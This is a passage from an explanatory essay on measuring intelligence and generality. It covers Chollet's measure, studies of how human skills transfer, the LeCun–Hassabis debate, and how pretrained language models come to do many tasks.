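| Tasks | The scope, or set of tasks that the system can learn and that somebody values |
| ω | How much people value the task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving it |
| p | The probability of one particular course of training; the sum covers every course that brings the system to θ |
| G | Generalization difficulty: the share of the solution still missing from the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training |
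| P | Prior knowledge: the share of the solution already in the system before training |
| E | Experience: the relevant information, new to the system, that training supplies, relative to the length of the solution |

Chollet defines the last three terms using Kolmogorov complexity. "The solution" is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the final test.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty, the least familiar term, with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". A very short program fits both by labeling every number above zero "true". In the test, the point −0.1 is also "true", so the program fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future may require keeping information that wasn't needed in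 the past.

The example proves that the simplest rule can fail, but not that it usually does, so it is consistent with the argument that learners succeed by preferring simple rules. If −0.1 had been false, the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong.

The next table shows the fraction G / (P + E) for four imaginary systems that learn the same task, with all other terms set to 1.

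| System | G | P | E | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.125 |
| Learner whose training covers every test situation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Program with the solution written in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because information it fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. Of the last two systems, one gets its skill from data and the other from hand-coding. Both score zero, even if they perform perfectly, because the test requires nothing new of them.

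Deep Blue belongs in the bottom row because its engineers did the learning. AlphaZero's training method does acquire skills, so it could score above zero. But it needed a huge number of games, and the positions in AlphaZero's match with Stockfish were probably much like those in its training games. The trained network no longer learns, so it scores zero, like Deep Blue.

Chollet does not present the formula as the only correct definition, and it is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's. Because prior knowledge is hard to quantify, he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. He applied that principle when he designed ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out each rule from about three examples.

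Chollet's formula also gives a system no credit for the useful tasks it already performs, even though a customer who needs one of them would pay nothing to adapt the system. Chollet accepts that skill alone is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. His formula is about tasks that the builders did not foresee, whereas Hayes-Roth complained about the cost of the next task, foreseen or not.

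### Is intelligence always relative to a task?

Both measures depend on the assumption that a system keeps the same degree of intelligence from one task to the next. Barack and Jaegle (2022) reject this assumption in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, which may include tools, language and other agents. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb if someone connects them, but none of them can alone. Similarly, an agent's performance generally changes when its surroundings do. They conclude that intelligence is particular to a task and a context, and that there is no common scale for comparing different agents.

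Hayes-Roth's experience with expert systems supports the first part of this argument, since the same program could do well in one company and be useless in another. Even so, two systems can still be compared. Chollet agrees that intelligence has no absolute scale, and for that reason rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all of it in one way. He proposes naming a scope and comparing systems within it. Physical fitness is a similar idea. Nobody is fit for life on the surface of Venus, and people may disagree about how to weigh swimming against running, but it still makes sense to call one person fitter than another. Chollet likewise considers the human mind general only in relation to human tasks.

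The choice of scope is subjective, but many comparisons hardly depend on it. If one system does at least as well as another on every task in the scope, and better on some, it ranks higher whatever weight each task gets. A chess engine is better than a person at chess, so their ranking does depend on the weights. But the engine ranks higher only if chess gets nearly all the weight and cooking, driving and conversation get almost none.

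## How far do human skills transfer, and how many variables can people handle?

A person who plays chess can usually also cook, drive and hold a conversation, but this doesn't show that learning chess helped with any of these. Hayes-Roth wanted systems that could move from one task to another as people do, and in 1998 he said that minds can handle dozens of variables at once. Psychologists have tested both abilities and found that people are worse at each than one might expect.

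### Marking words on a page

Around 1900, many teachers believed that school subjects trained general powers such as attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. Five people practiced marking every word that contained both an e and an s until they were considerably faster. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of 500 capital letters.

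People often do better on a second attempt even without practice, so Thorndike and Woodworth gave three of the tests twice to eight other people who did not practice in between. This group took 5 to 14% less time on the second attempt but missed more words.

The five who had practiced improved most in accuracy with the pairs s and p, and e and r, each of which shares a letter with the pair they had practiced. In another experiment, one person spent about 250 minutes practicing marking verbs, which cut the time for a set of pages by 30% and the errors by half. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the time fell by only 4% and the errors rose from 15 to 50.

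Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough and warned against relying on any individual's record, partly because some pages were harder than others. But psychologists still use their conclusion that practice carries over to the extent that two tasks share elements, such as looking for the letter s. This describes programs fairly well too, since alpha-beta search carries over only to games that share certain elements with chess.

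### What a chess master remembers

In 1909 the Cuban chess player José Raúl Capablanca walked around a circle of tables, took two or three seconds over each move, and won all 28 games. He supposedly claimed to see only one move ahead, but always the correct one. *The Expert Mind* (2006), an accessible account of a century of research on expertise by the journalist and chess player Philip E. Ross in Scientific American, starts with Capablanca's feat.

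The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found some support for this in 1938, when he asked players to think aloud about a position. Grandmasters considered hardly more possibilities than ordinary experts, but better ones. Later researchers found that grandmasters do search more deeply when a position requires exact calculation. De Groot also showed players a position and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters could usually do so perfectly after a few seconds of viewing, while beginners remembered very little after thirty.

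Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave this memory test to three players, from a novice to a master, with five seconds to look at the board. The master did much better than the others on positions from real games, but this advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer, explained the result with "chunks", familiar patterns that a person remembers as single units.

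Ross illustrates chunks with the sentence "Mary had a little lamb". It is 18 chunks for someone who knows only the letters, five for someone who knows the words but not their meaning, and part of a single larger chunk for someone who knows the rhyme. Similarly, a chess master may see a position with 20 pieces as five or six groups. Simon estimated that a grandmaster knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns.

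These patterns are about as specific to chess as Deep Blue's evaluation function. According to Ross, grandmasters do no better than other people on general memory tests. Similarly, taxi drivers have an exceptional memory for street names listed in the order of a route, but not for street names in random order.

Three players are a very small sample, and Simon later corrected part of the result in a paper with Fernand Gobet. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996) found that stronger players remember random positions better too. The difference is small, and may arise because even a random position contains a few familiar patterns by chance.

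Ross's other conclusion, that experts are "made, not born", is more doubtful. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015), in *Rethinking Expertise*, cite an analysis of 88 studies in which deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance at games, 21% in music and 18% in sports. Practice clearly matters, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and other causes, including general mental ability and genes, could account for some of it. If general ability helps people become good at chess, strong players may do well at other things even if playing chess did not improve their other skills.

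### Do chess lessons help at school?

Ross also wrote that ability in one area tends not to transfer to another, citing Thorndike's finding that studying Latin did not improve students' English. The chess blogger Goeller replied in *"Expert Mind" Online* (2006) that many studies had found wider benefits for children who learn chess, and that school chess programs depend on this idea.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) summarizes the pair's earlier review, which combined the results of 24 studies of chess instruction, with about 2,800 children who learned chess and 2,400 who did not. The chess groups did better by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading and writing. The overall difference means that the average child in the chess group scored higher than about 63% of the comparison group.

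But most of the comparison groups had carried on with school as usual, and any exciting new activity with an enthusiastic teacher might have raised the chess groups' scores. Researchers can check for this with an active control group, which receives a different new activity for the same number of hours. Only one of the chess studies included an active control group, and the effect in that study was 0.10.

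The type of control group can make a large difference in studies of other kinds of training. Compared with ordinary control groups, music lessons improved children's other skills by 0.25 standard deviations, and exercises for working memory (holding information in mind while using it) did so by 0.18. Compared with active control groups, the effects were 0.03 and 0.05. Even against active control groups, the memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44, which is an example of near transfer.

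Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later reanalyzed all these kinds of training with one method. For chess, the effect on other skills was 0.13 across nine samples. When they included only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it fell to 0.01. They conclude that far transfer from such training does not exist, but the corrected figure for chess comes from only three samples.

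*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports two classroom experiments in Italy that were designed to fill this gap and support the same conclusion. In the first, 233 children had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of checkers or neither, then took a mathematics test scored out of six. In the second, 52 children had 15 hours of chess or Go in place of some of their mathematics and science lessons, or kept their normal timetable. The table gives average scores, adjusted for how well the children had done beforehand.

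| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| Checkers or Go | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| Normal lessons only | 1.83 | 2.60 |

None of the differences between chess and the other groups was statistically significant. The scores in the first experiment were also very low, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a small gain.

A much larger British trial is harder to dismiss. Researchers randomly assigned classes so that 1,965 children received a year of chess lessons and 1,900 did not. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in national exams in mathematics, science and literacy. The trial had no active control group, but that flaw would normally make chess look more beneficial than it is. Researchers also did not test the children immediately after the lessons, so they could have missed a benefit that faded.

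Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of mental ability. They think the most likely explanation is that able people are more often attracted to chess and succeed at it. So it can be reasonable to guess that a strong player will be good at other things, even if chess lessons didn't cause that ability.

### Arithmetic in a market and in a classroom

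Even skills that look almost identical may fail to transfer. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) studied children who sell goods in Indian markets. Researchers posing as customers asked for awkward quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees per kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. The child had to work out 16 + 21 = 37 rupees and give change from a 200-rupee note. Nearly all the children succeeded by the second try, usually doing the arithmetic in their heads.

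The researchers then gave the children ordinary school exercises. In Delhi they compared 400 of these working children with 200 schoolchildren of similar age, hardly any of whom had ever handled a sale.

| Task | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three market sales (real for the working children, pretend for the others) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Described sales, average of five | 76% | 96% |
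| Written division | 15% | 56% |

The working children could also solve many problems about goods they did not sell, so they had not merely memorized prices. Paying them for correct answers made no difference. The schoolchildren struggled when they had to act as sellers, even though they could use pen and paper and take as long as they liked.

Most of the working children had attended school too, but the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead. That difference could explain some of the gap in written division. It could not explain why the same working children could calculate a customer's change but not do a simpler sum on paper.

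Far transfer does sometimes happen in schools. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analyzed a trial that randomly assigned 30 American schools to start a reading program in first grade or to continue as usual until third grade. The program taught children to read about science and social studies, but they also did better in mathematics, even 14 months after the program ended. Better reading explained about half of that gain.

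The mathematics tests consisted mostly of word problems, so a child had to read well to do well on them. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's account, because nearly every school subject involves reading, while very few involve chess skills such as spotting a weak pawn. It also suggests that people's generality comes from skills that many tasks share. An adult starting a new job does not need to transfer much from the last one if both require reading, talking and handling objects, which the adult learned long ago.

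### Four variables at a time

Hayes-Roth's "dozens of variables" could mean storing many facts, adding up their effects, or, hardest of all, working out how each variable changes the effects of the others. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) set out to measure how many variables people can relate in this last way.

Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 3 points higher than frozen, but fresh carrot cake 5 points higher than frozen. The effect of freshness depends on the flavor, so these two variables interact, and the size of the interaction is 5 − 3 = 2. Now suppose the interaction is 2 only for cakes with icing, and 6 for cakes without icing. Then three variables interact, because the interaction between freshness and flavor depends on icing. Four variables would interact if the difference between 2 and 6 depended on a fourth variable.

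Halford and colleagues showed people bar graphs of invented data and asked them to complete a partial description of each graph. Each variable had two values, so a graph of two variables needed 4 bars, and graphs of three, four and five variables needed 8, 16 and 32. To make sure that people were not just struggling with more bars, the researchers compared one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions, which also used 16 bars in total.

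The 30 participants were academics and graduate students who were used to reading such graphs. They were significantly slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. One said, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back", according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a press release on the experiment. The researchers concluded that people can handle at most about four interacting variables.

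People usually get around this limit by treating several things as one. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, gives the example of a baker who thinks "add the eggs" rather than "add the first egg, add the second egg". The researchers chose unfamiliar problems that people could not simplify in this way. They therefore measured what people can do without preparation, which is much less than experts can do in their own field.

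The limit on storing separate items is similar. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put it at five to nine, while *The Magical Mystery Four*, a more recent review, puts it at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Practice can make each item hold much more. Ullén and colleagues describe a volunteer who went from remembering seven digits to almost 80 after more than a year and a half of practice. He knew a lot about running, so he grouped the digits into running times, and then grouped the groups.

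### When a simple sum does better

Many practical judgments do not require people to work out interactions. An admissions officer who predicts a student's grades might do well enough by adding up test scores and earlier grades. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed evidence that such sums predict better than professionals who rely on intuition. A linear model, as statisticians call it, has the form

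prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the case and each w is the weight it gets. In a "proper" model, a statistician calculates the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes found that "improper" models, with weights that nobody has optimized, also beat intuition, even if every fact gets the same weight.

This is less surprising if one calculates how little the weights may matter. Say that two unrelated facts are on the same scale, and the first really matters twice as much as the second. The best sum is then 2x₁ + x₂. The correlation between this sum and the equally weighted one, x₁ + x₂, is

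3 / (√5 × √2) ≈ 0.95

where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the facts are themselves correlated at 0.5, as a student's grades in two subjects might be, the figure rises to 0.98. Getting the weights exactly right improves the prediction only slightly, while a person who weighs the same facts differently from one day to the next may lose much more.

Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's best-known example, a formula that predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In one dataset, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the opposite, so the formula was right about 40 of 42 couples. The sample is tiny, and no expert judged the same couples, so the example illustrates how simple a useful formula can be but is not evidence that experts do worse.

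Dawes's result casts doubt on the claim that people deal "differentially" with many variables, since professionals were supposed to be good at giving each fact its proper weight. Professionals are still needed to decide which facts belong in the sum. The comparison also covers only cases in which the facts are already numbers, and a doctor can notice that a patient is limping, which the formula cannot do.

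### What people do without thinking it through

People seem to handle far more variables when they do not reason about them deliberately. Someone crossing a busy station may have 20 people nearby, each with a position and velocity in two dimensions, or 80 changing numbers in total. Most adults can cross while talking on the phone without bumping into anyone. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers, and people can usually tell a kitchen from an office at a glance.

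These figures are counts of the variables available to the brain, which may use fewer. The walker might react only to the nearest two or three people, and a scene might be recognizable from a few large shapes. But four variables hardly seem enough to recognize a friend's face from any angle and in any light.

So Hayes-Roth was probably right about perception and practiced skill, but wrong if he meant deliberate reasoning about how variables interact. A chess master can take in 20 pieces because years of study have combined them into a few groups. The academics in Halford's experiment had no such learning to draw on, and could not cope with five variables. Hayes-Roth's claim therefore depends on his phrase "adapted through learning".

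This may also help explain why expert systems captured less than their builders hoped. A knowledge engineer could record only what an expert could put into words, and people can probably state only rules with a few interacting conditions. SACON's rule about metal fatigue, for instance, combined four. It was much harder to write down what the expert recognized at a glance.

### Learning a new video game

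People still learn many new tasks much faster than the self-taught game programs of the 2010s did, partly because few tasks are entirely new to them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this familiarity helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids dangers, then made versions with the same rules but a different appearance. Some versions replaced recognizable things with plain blocks. Others disguised where the objects were, or made things that worked alike look different.

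People finished the original game in about two minutes but needed more than twenty for the most heavily disguised versions. Knowing what a particular picture meant was useful, but more general expectations were critical, such as the idea that a scene contains separate objects worth investigating and that things that look alike will behave alike. Much of the players' speed therefore came from knowledge they had before they started playing.

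Brenden Lake and colleagues had already argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that such knowledge is central to human learning. Infants expect objects to persist, to move along unbroken paths and not to pass through one another. They also treat other people as having goals. Lake and colleagues added that people learn by building causal explanations, which they can later use for purposes they did not foresee.

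Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's Atari agent trained on it for the equivalent of more than 900 hours and still played far worse than a professional games tester who had practiced for two hours. A person who has learned Frostbite can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or letting a friend win. The agent would have needed retraining because it had learned only how to increase its score.

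Comparing two hours with 900 is unfair in one respect, because the tester had also spent a lifetime among objects and other people, and evolution may have supplied some of the tester's expectations before that. Chollet's measure of intelligence would reduce the tester's advantage, since it divides what a system learns by its prior knowledge as well as its experience. But for someone who wants the next task done soon, prior knowledge helps however it was acquired. In the cost formula, childhood is a very large shared base that is already complete by the time people apply for a job.

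### Are people general at all?

If so much of human learning depends on knowledge suited to the human world, people may be specialists who seem general because most of the tasks they meet suit them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, took this view in December 2025, when he said that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains "are in fact extremely general".

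Hassabis claimed that the brain resembles a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation any computer can. Given enough time, memory and data, he argued, the brain could learn anything computable. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, and he was not claiming that people have universal intelligence as Legg and Hutter's formula defines it, which would mean doing well in every environment that a computer could simulate. He also thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, and that a person could learn to play it as well as Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player.

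LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said the person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He also calculated that a brain can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways to sort the optic nerve's possible signals into two classes. If each of the nerve's million fibers carries a yes or a no, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them. A brain with 10^14 connections, each described by 32 bits, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states.

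The calculation is correct, but nearly all of those ways of sorting have no pattern, like most of the problems in the no-free-lunch average. No physical system could represent more than a tiny fraction of them, so the calculation does not distinguish a person from Deep Blue. Hassabis's standard has a different weakness for comparing systems, which is that it allows unlimited time and data, whereas Hayes-Roth complained about how much time and money the next task would take.

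Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people judge one another's abilities by human standards. Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can now beat him easily. People find walking easy and chess hard because their ancestors' survival depended on moving around, not because walking is simpler. The human limit of four interacting variables fits this argument well, since a computer can calculate a five-way interaction instantly.

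Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can learn an impressive range of things, but object to calling that range general. They propose that AI researchers aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have this if it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills rather than by how many it already has.

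They also predict that specialized systems will outperform general ones. They argue that a system that predicts how proteins fold will do this better than one that must also fold laundry, unless the general system contains specialized parts. They support this partly with the no-free-lunch theorem, which cannot settle the question for real tasks. Their better argument is that memory and computing are limited, and unrelated tasks may compete for them. But they acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can also help one another, so which system does better must depend on the tasks.

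If generality is a matter of degree, much of the dispute over the word disappears. Both sides could accept that people are far more general than a chess engine and far less general than a system that could do everything computable, and they could probably also agree that learning speed matters. Deciding which tasks count is harder. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude tasks without "utility", to avoid an endless list of pointless ones, but leave it to others to define the term. Chollet limits his scope to the range of human tasks, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject as too narrow because machines might do useful things no person can.

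## How does one pretrained model come to do many tasks?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, begin with general training that serves many later tasks, much as a human childhood does. Their builders train a neural network on an enormous and varied collection of text before giving it any particular task. This pretraining gives the network the kind of general knowledge that Lenat wanted Cyc to have, but nobody has to write it down as facts or rules.

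### One format for every task

A network that turns text into more text can attempt many tasks because people can write the inputs and outputs of those tasks as text. The input might be a patient's symptoms, a contract or a list of chess moves, and the output a diagnosis, a summary or the next move. The network may do some of these tasks badly, but AlphaZero's chess network could not even attempt Go, because its inputs and outputs did not match that game's.

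A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more, is the same for every task.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) traces the idea of using one model for many tasks to a 2018 proposal to recast jobs such as summarizing a text or judging its tone as questions with written answers. A year later, researchers at OpenAI showed that larger networks trained on Internet text did better at all of these jobs. They used the transformer, a network design that its inventors had proposed in 2017 specifically for machine translation. The transformer has proved useful for many more kinds of tasks than alpha-beta search did.

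Later models also convert images and sound into tokens. Physical tasks such as folding laundry fit the format less well, because a person or machine still has to move the clothes.

### Why predicting a word can require doing the task

In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of a real document. The penalty for each prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. This is one bit when p is 1/2 and ten bits when p is 1/1,024. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty.

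The table compares two imaginary models. One predicts only what kind of word should come next and spreads its probability evenly over all words of that kind. The other can do the task and gives the right word a probability of 0.9. For simplicity, each answer counts as one token.

| Text so far | What comes next | Candidates of the right kind | Penalty without doing the task | Penalty when doing it |
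|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bat flew out of the cave. In French: La | chauve-souris | 5,000 | 12.3 | 0.15 |
| 47 + 38 = | 85 | 90 | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nf6 4. | Qxf7# | 40 | 5.3 | 0.15 |

To translate "bat", a model has to choose between the French word for the animal and *batte*, the word for the thing that hits a ball. Both can follow "La", so only "flew" and "cave" show which is right. In the sum, only one of the 90 two-digit numbers is correct. In the chess game, White's queen captures a pawn and gives checkmate, which the # sign records. The text contains no board, so a model has to work out from the moves where the queen and the bishop that protects it now stand.

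Nobody tells the network that these are three different tasks. The same penalty applies to each, and training adjusts the same set of weights.

A network can sometimes memorize answers instead of learning the skill. This checkmate is a famous beginners' trap that appears on many web pages. Similarly, there are only 8,100 ways to pair two two-digit numbers, so a large network could store all the sums. But there are 810 billion ways to pair two six-digit numbers, so a network that has to predict many of those sums does better if its weights encode a procedure for adding.

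Training a model to predict text also rewards it for imitating work that is done badly. The best prediction may be a blunder if the text is a game between two beginners, or a wrong sum if it is a homework sheet full of mistakes.

Larger networks trained on more text make better predictions. Researchers found that prediction error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing reduces it by roughly the same percentage if the network's size and the amount of text grow in the right ratio. Kearns gives this regularity much of the credit for the surge of investment in AI. The computing used for the largest training runs grew tenfold about every five years before the transformer, and has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years since.

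### From predicting text to following a request

A pretrained model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this in-context learning widely known in 2020, when it translated text, answered questions and did simple arithmetic after a few examples.

Suppose the prompt is "2 → 4, 3 → 9, 5 →". The first pair fits doubling, squaring and adding two. The second pair rules out doubling and adding two, so a good model gives 25 a high probability. Infinitely many other rules fit both pairs, but pretraining favors squaring because people who write such lists usually have a simple rule in mind. Pretraining also teaches the model to infer rules from earlier text, since documents are full of glossaries, price lists and tables whose next line is easier to predict from the lines above. What the model learns from the examples in a prompt lasts only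 while they remain there.

A pretrained model is still awkward to use. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of requests followed by good responses, a step called instruction tuning. They often train it further on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Instruction tuning mainly makes abilities from pretraining easier to use, and adds fairly little knowledge. People can ask for what they want without phrasing each request as the beginning of a suitable document.

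Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond imitation. Developers choose problems with answers that a program can check, such as sums, proofs in a formal notation, or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem and writes out its steps. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. If all 16 fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing, so developers need hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

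Unlike AlphaZero, a language model starts this training with what it has learned from text, so some of its early attempts at a problem are likely to succeed. It learns to reason in long chains, check its results and try another approach when one fails. The method suits mathematics and programming much better than tasks whose results a program can't judge.

Tools make up for some remaining weaknesses. The software around a model, called its harness, gives it written instructions on which tools it may use and how to call them. If the model writes a line of code that follows these instructions, the harness runs the code and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. This gives the model exact arithmetic, current information and a way to act on other computers. A language model may need only a paragraph of instructions to use a tool, because both the request and the result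 are text. To make AlphaZero use a calculator, a programmer would have had to change the network's outputs and retrain it.

### Do the abilities hang together?

A single network might still hold thousands of unrelated skills. Researchers use a method from psychology to look for something the skills share. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor behind the scores. Such a factor explains 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). To apply the method to language models, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

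If there are k benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of r, the largest component explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If the benchmarks are unrelated, r is 0 and the share is only 1/k. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations (each is one model at one effort setting) on 12 benchmarks, ranging from graduate-level science questions to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. The formula then gives a share of (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or 81%, and the actual share was 79.4%.

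Zhu also left out each of the four benchmarks of professional and tool-using work in turn, and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation and three factors accounted for 81%, so one number captures most of the differences between the models, but not quite all.

Other analyses give shares from about half to nine-tenths. The lowest comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI. Krakauer's is the highest, at 90%, but it is based on only 19 models and five benchmarks. Larger samples give shares in between. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, reports 65.6% across 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156.

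These studies measure the share in different ways, and not all of them find a single factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, found three substantial factors in the scores of 29 models. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but up to three factors are larger than chance would produce.

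The factor partly reflects model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything, but size does not explain all of it. Kearns tested this on 19 kinds of puzzle from a public leaderboard. The largest factor explained 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared, and model size accounted for slightly less than half of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

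Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The largest factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample is small, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 percentage points. The adjustment is also crude, because newer models really are better and it removes some of that improvement.

The result also depends on statistical choices. When Kearns rescaled the scores, the dominant factor split into two large ones of 41% and 37%, even before any adjustment for size. A similar change in Zhu's data instead raised the largest factor's share to 91.8%. It seems safe to say that the scores rise and fall together to a considerable degree, but not to read much into the exact percentage.

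Shared training data is harder to rule out. Krakauer points out that all these models learn from overlapping collections of Internet text, and that companies train them with known benchmarks in mind. A model might do well at both law and chemistry because its developers collected good texts on both, even if learning law doesn't help it with chemistry. Nobody can correct for this effect without knowing what data each company used.

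Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component of the scores, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of the time were unusually good at tasks that require using a computer and less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched the company's known priorities.

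Users may hardly notice the difference, because adapting the model to a task (a in the cost formula) can take little work in either world. But in a contingent world, this is only because the developer already put work into that kind of task when building the base (B), and the base may not cover the next unusual task.

The common factor also does not measure how many tasks a model can do. If every model failed completely at some task, they would all get the same score on it, so the task would not affect any correlation. More direct evidence of breadth comes from Epoch AI, which reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, against 0.79 within a category. The models that do best in one field are usually among the best in others, whereas AlphaZero's chess network had no score outside chess.

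### How general models overtook special ones in mathematics

Some researchers have argued that a language model is still narrow in an important sense. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, called such models "closed-scope" systems. They can do only some of the tasks that people have illustrated on the Internet, but that range is so broad that the models can seem general. Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", contrasted them with people, who keep inventing tasks that nobody could do a century earlier. Mathematics is a good test of this argument because the Internet does not contain proofs of open problems.

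In 2024 the best AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, came from systems built for mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems, which was worth a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 dealt only with geometry. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so people had to translate the problems first. Neither system could have written an essay, but the divide between specialized and general systems was already incomplete, because AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's learning method with a pretrained language model.

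A year later, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. Both had some preparation in mathematics. Google DeepMind said it had trained its model, a version of Gemini, on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than a method specific to the contest, but mathematics is one of the main sources of checkable problems for such training.

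By the fall of 2026, such models were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize Problems without expecting it to solve any. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours, using millions of dollars' worth of computing.

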